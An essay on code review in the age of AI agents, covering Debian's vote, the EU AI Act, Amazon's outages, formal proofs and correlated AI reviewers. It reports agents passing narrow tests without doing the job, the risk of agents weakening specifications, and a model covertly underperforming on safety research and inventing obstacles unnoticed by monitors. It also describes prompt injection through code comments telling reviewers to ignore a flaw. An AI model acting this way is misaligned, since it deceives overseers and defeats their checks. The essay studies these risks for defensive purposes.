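The Debian project, whose volunteers maintain a free operating system, also relies on the person submitting work to check it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records an August vote on eight proposals. Under the winning text, the project neither endorses nor forbids AI tools. It expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and encourages but does not require them to disclose AI use.

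One losing proposal would have banned AI-written contributions, partly to protect reviewers. Its supporters argued that newcomers who submit AI output can burn reviewers out and don't learn enough to replace the ones who leave. The ban needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above", but 144 voters preferred the ban and 257 preferred "none of the above".

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that Debian added no new check and is relying on human review while the growing volume of contributions makes that review harder. Contributors who check their own work will probably remove the easy faults first and leave more of the hard ones for reviewers, as with the self-review that company developers favoured.

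### What EU law covers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems, which the Act calls automation bias.

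Awareness is a weak remedy, judging by the students who followed wrong automated advice despite being warned. A right to override the system helps only someone who has noticed a mistake. The article's first paragraph may demand more, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a company would struggle to show if its overseers missed most planted errors.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. Separate checks should work better than joint ones, but both people still start from the same match, as both members of the simulated flight crews saw the same faulty aid.

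None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The rules for AI in regulated products will follow in 2028.

Nor does Article 14 cover coding tools in general. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide, describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk:

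- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under listed EU laws, such as those on machinery or medical devices.
- It serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education.

Writing and reviewing software is not one of the eight areas. In critical infrastructure, the category covers only AI that acts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Draft guidelines exclude AI that merely supports or optimises operations, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. An agent that writes a water company's billing software would therefore fall outside the category.

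If an agent wrote the code for the fire alarm system, Article 14 would apply to the finished system. But Article 14 covers human oversight of a system in use, so it would not by itself require anyone to read the agent's code.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including one that lasted six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The *Financial Times* then reported that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, citing an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, covers both this report and Amazon's denial that it requires any such approval.

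In its own published account, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

According to Roytburg, the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day reset in which engineers working on 335 critical systems must get two reviews before deploying a change.

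These reports may be compatible with Amazon's denial, because a rule for every change to a critical system is not specifically about AI tools. Amazon has confirmed one new review requirement, introduced after an earlier outage in its cloud business. The Stack reports that the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, without specifying who counts as a peer. It is still unclear whether Amazon ever introduced the senior sign-off rule.

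Such a rule might not have prevented the incident that did involve AI. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This looks like a commission error, and a person was already in a position to stop it. A senior engineer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked whether it was.

### Responsibility without control

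Amazon attributed that incident to "user error", though it also blamed its own systems for letting the error spread so far. In a "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper of that name, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

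Ben Green made a similar criticism of public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, a nominal overseer can make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

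A code reviewer is in this position if ten changes arrive each day and the reviewer has time to read only three. The reviewer's name goes on all ten approvals, but the manager who set the workload may have had more influence over what passed review.

Defenders of human review reply that somebody must still be responsible for the software. An AI reviewer cannot lose its job or face a lawsuit, and users may need a person to explain a failure and fix it. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues propose in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) that agents do more of the inspection while people keep the main decisions, partly to preserve accountability and the team's understanding of its code.

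That reply is more convincing about what happens after a failure than about preventing one, since making pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. Accountability also needn't rest with a reviewer. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed people on who is responsible when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. In that survey, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*).

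Green's objection would be much weaker if reviewers had enough time and could reject a change without penalty, and if their companies measured what share of defects they caught. A company that will not meet these conditions would do better to name the manager who accepted the risk.

### The case for removing the reader

*The End of Code Review* argues that requiring people to review code written by agents is unworkable. Reviewers approve changes that look right because real scrutiny would take too long, so review delays the work and gives the company little protection. AI reviewers can work at any hour, reading the whole file, its history and its tests, fixing faults and rerunning the tests. The paper proposes keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally responsible.

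Its argument about cost can be put as a formula. A human review pays for itself if

*h* × *p* × *D* > *r*

where *p* is the share of changes still faulty when they reach the person, *h* is the person's hit rate, *D* is the cost of an escaped fault and *r* is the cost of a review. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes.

| Situation | Share faulty | Human hit rate | Review pays if a fault costs more than |
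|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review first | 2% | 60% | 21 hours |
| AI has removed nine faults in ten | 0.2% | 60% | 208 hours |
| The same, but the AI's review anchors the person | 0.2% | 14% | 893 hours |

The last hit rate is the rough estimate from the GPT-4 experiment. With these invented fault rates, reading every change to a button's colour wastes time, but a leak of customer records could easily cost more than 893 hours of work. The formula leaves out what reviewers learn from reading, and the paper concedes that informal conversations between colleagues would need a replacement.

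*The End of Code Review* presents no new data, and much of its evidence is about agents fixing known problems rather than finding unknown ones. But some teams already work roughly this way. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, told its AI team in early 2026 that people must not write or review code.

OpenAI described a less absolute version in *Harness engineering* (2026), in which people could review changes but didn't have to. A team that began with three engineers built an internal product of about a million lines in five months, with agents writing all the code and doing nearly all the reviewing. The team kept few checks that could block a merge, reasoning that agents could fix mistakes with little effort, while waiting for people would hold up the work.

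This is strong evidence that a small team can build working software without reading most of the code. It is weaker evidence for software where mistakes are hard to undo. An internal tool can recover after an hour's outage, but fixing a security flaw doesn't undo the theft of a password. OpenAI's engineers also spent a fifth of their week cleaning up poor code before they automated that work too.

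### Tests that the agent cannot change

A team that stops reading code needs another way to check that it works, and the obvious one is testing. But OWASP warns that tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

StrongDM's coding agents had found ways to pass narrow tests without doing the job, so the company kept descriptions of what users should be able to do, called scenarios, outside the codebase, where the agents could not see them. It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack so that it could run the software through many scenarios without using the real services.

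Hidden scenarios are harder to cheat, but they cover only the situations somebody thought of. The faulty login check could pass them all if nobody thought to run one on a server in New York.

### Proofs and what they leave to people

A mathematical proof can cover every input. The team writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do or must never do. An AI then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. Nobody has to trust the AI or read its reasoning, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

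Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, an operating system core, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it had found.

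Each proof covers only what its specification states. One shows that, for any input up to a set size, single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. This is far stronger than passing a thousand tests, but it does not show that the library calculates the right answers or that every program using it is safe.

The login check shows how a correct proof can hide an error in a program. Let *u* be the expiry time and *t* the current time, both in universal time, and let *z* be the server's offset from it, which is −5 hours in New York in winter.

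the code treats a login as expired when *u* < *t* + *z*

the team wanted it to expire when *u* < *t*

If the specification is "return true when `expires_at` is earlier than `now()`", the code meets it and the proof succeeds, but logins still last five hours too long. If the specification describes real moments in time, the proof fails for any server with a different offset, and the team discovers the fault.

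So people judge the specification instead of the code. It may be much shorter, and they can consider what the program should do without following how it does it. But people can rubber-stamp a specification too, particularly if an agent wrote it and the checker has just reported success. An agent that weakens a test to make it pass could also weaken a specification to make it provable. The people who know what the software is for should therefore write the important requirements, or at least approve them before seeing the code.

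### When AI reviewers share blind spots

Most code changes have no proof of correctness, so teams that remove human reviewers rely heavily on AI ones, and usually use several as a safeguard. As with two people reading the same mammogram, two AI reviewers that each miss 20% of faults will both miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% still get through.

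The table's middle column assumes that a tenth of all faults are invisible to every AI reviewer and that each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the remaining faults, so each still misses 20% overall.

| AI reviewers | Unrelated misses | A tenth of faults invisible to all | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

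When AI reviewers share a blind spot, adding more of them soon helps little. Adding a third to two would lower the share of escaped faults from 11.1% to 10.1%. Adding a person who found 40% of the remaining faults instead would lower it to 6.7%. Even a person who found 14% of them, like the reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments, would lower it to 9.6%. A weak reviewer can thus be more useful than another strong one that misses the same faults.

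*The End of Code Review* acknowledges that blind spots may overlap when one family of models both writes and reviews the code. It recommends using reviewers based on different models, requiring all of them to approve a change, and having them report when they are unsure. Using different models should help, but they may still share blind spots because they learn from much of the same public code. Requiring unanimous approval also increases false alarms. If each of five reviewers wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, and their errors are unrelated, the group will block 23% of sound changes.

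An attacker could also make several AI reviewers fail together by adding a code comment that tells them to ignore a security hole, a trick known as prompt injection. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that no defence fully solves this. A human reader might find such a comment suspicious.

Teams can use planted faults to measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 faults and their misses are unrelated, about four faults would be missed by both. If both miss the same 15, the second reviewer is adding little. Testing AI reviewers this way is easier than testing people, because an AI reviewer can go through hundreds of dummy changes without delaying anyone's work.

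At many companies, the reviewer of AI-generated code seems to have little independence from its author. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey had 377 respondents, of whom 325 finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work. The answers also don't show whether the reviewer was the same model or could see the author's reasoning.

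Most of these organisations had not removed people from code review. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 29% work where agents review their own code and people also review most or all of it. But 58% said reviewers understand the intent of AI-generated code without following every detail. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags, which catches false alarms but not the problems the tool misses.

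There is little evidence yet on whether AI reviewers improve the result. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. In projects that adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents, decisions came faster when agents started the review or several agents took part, but the quality of review did not improve. Faster review of the same quality would still be a gain, and is roughly what advocates of replacing human reviewers promise. But the projects chose when to use agents, so the comparison cannot establish the agents' effect on speed or quality.

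### An AI that did worse work without saying so

Two AI reviewers might also be reluctant to do the same kinds of work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as AI capabilities research, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, for example about teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many such tasks openly. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find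 the exact cause.

The experiment concerned writing code, so it does not show that AI reviewers hold back. But a reviewer that did would be hard to detect, because "no issues found" looks the same whether it searched carefully or hardly searched. If a reviewer that normally caught 80% of faults declined in the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra's output, it would catch 50%, and the share of faults it missed would rise from 20% to 50%. A second copy of the same model might have the same doubts about the same changes, and so provide no protection where it was most needed.

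This might not show up in an average hit rate if the affected changes were rare. OpenAI found the gap because it gave the model equivalent tasks under different descriptions. A team could test its AI reviewers similarly by planting the same fault in two copies of a change, describing one as routine maintenance and the other as work on a monitoring system, and comparing how often the reviewer finds the fault in each.
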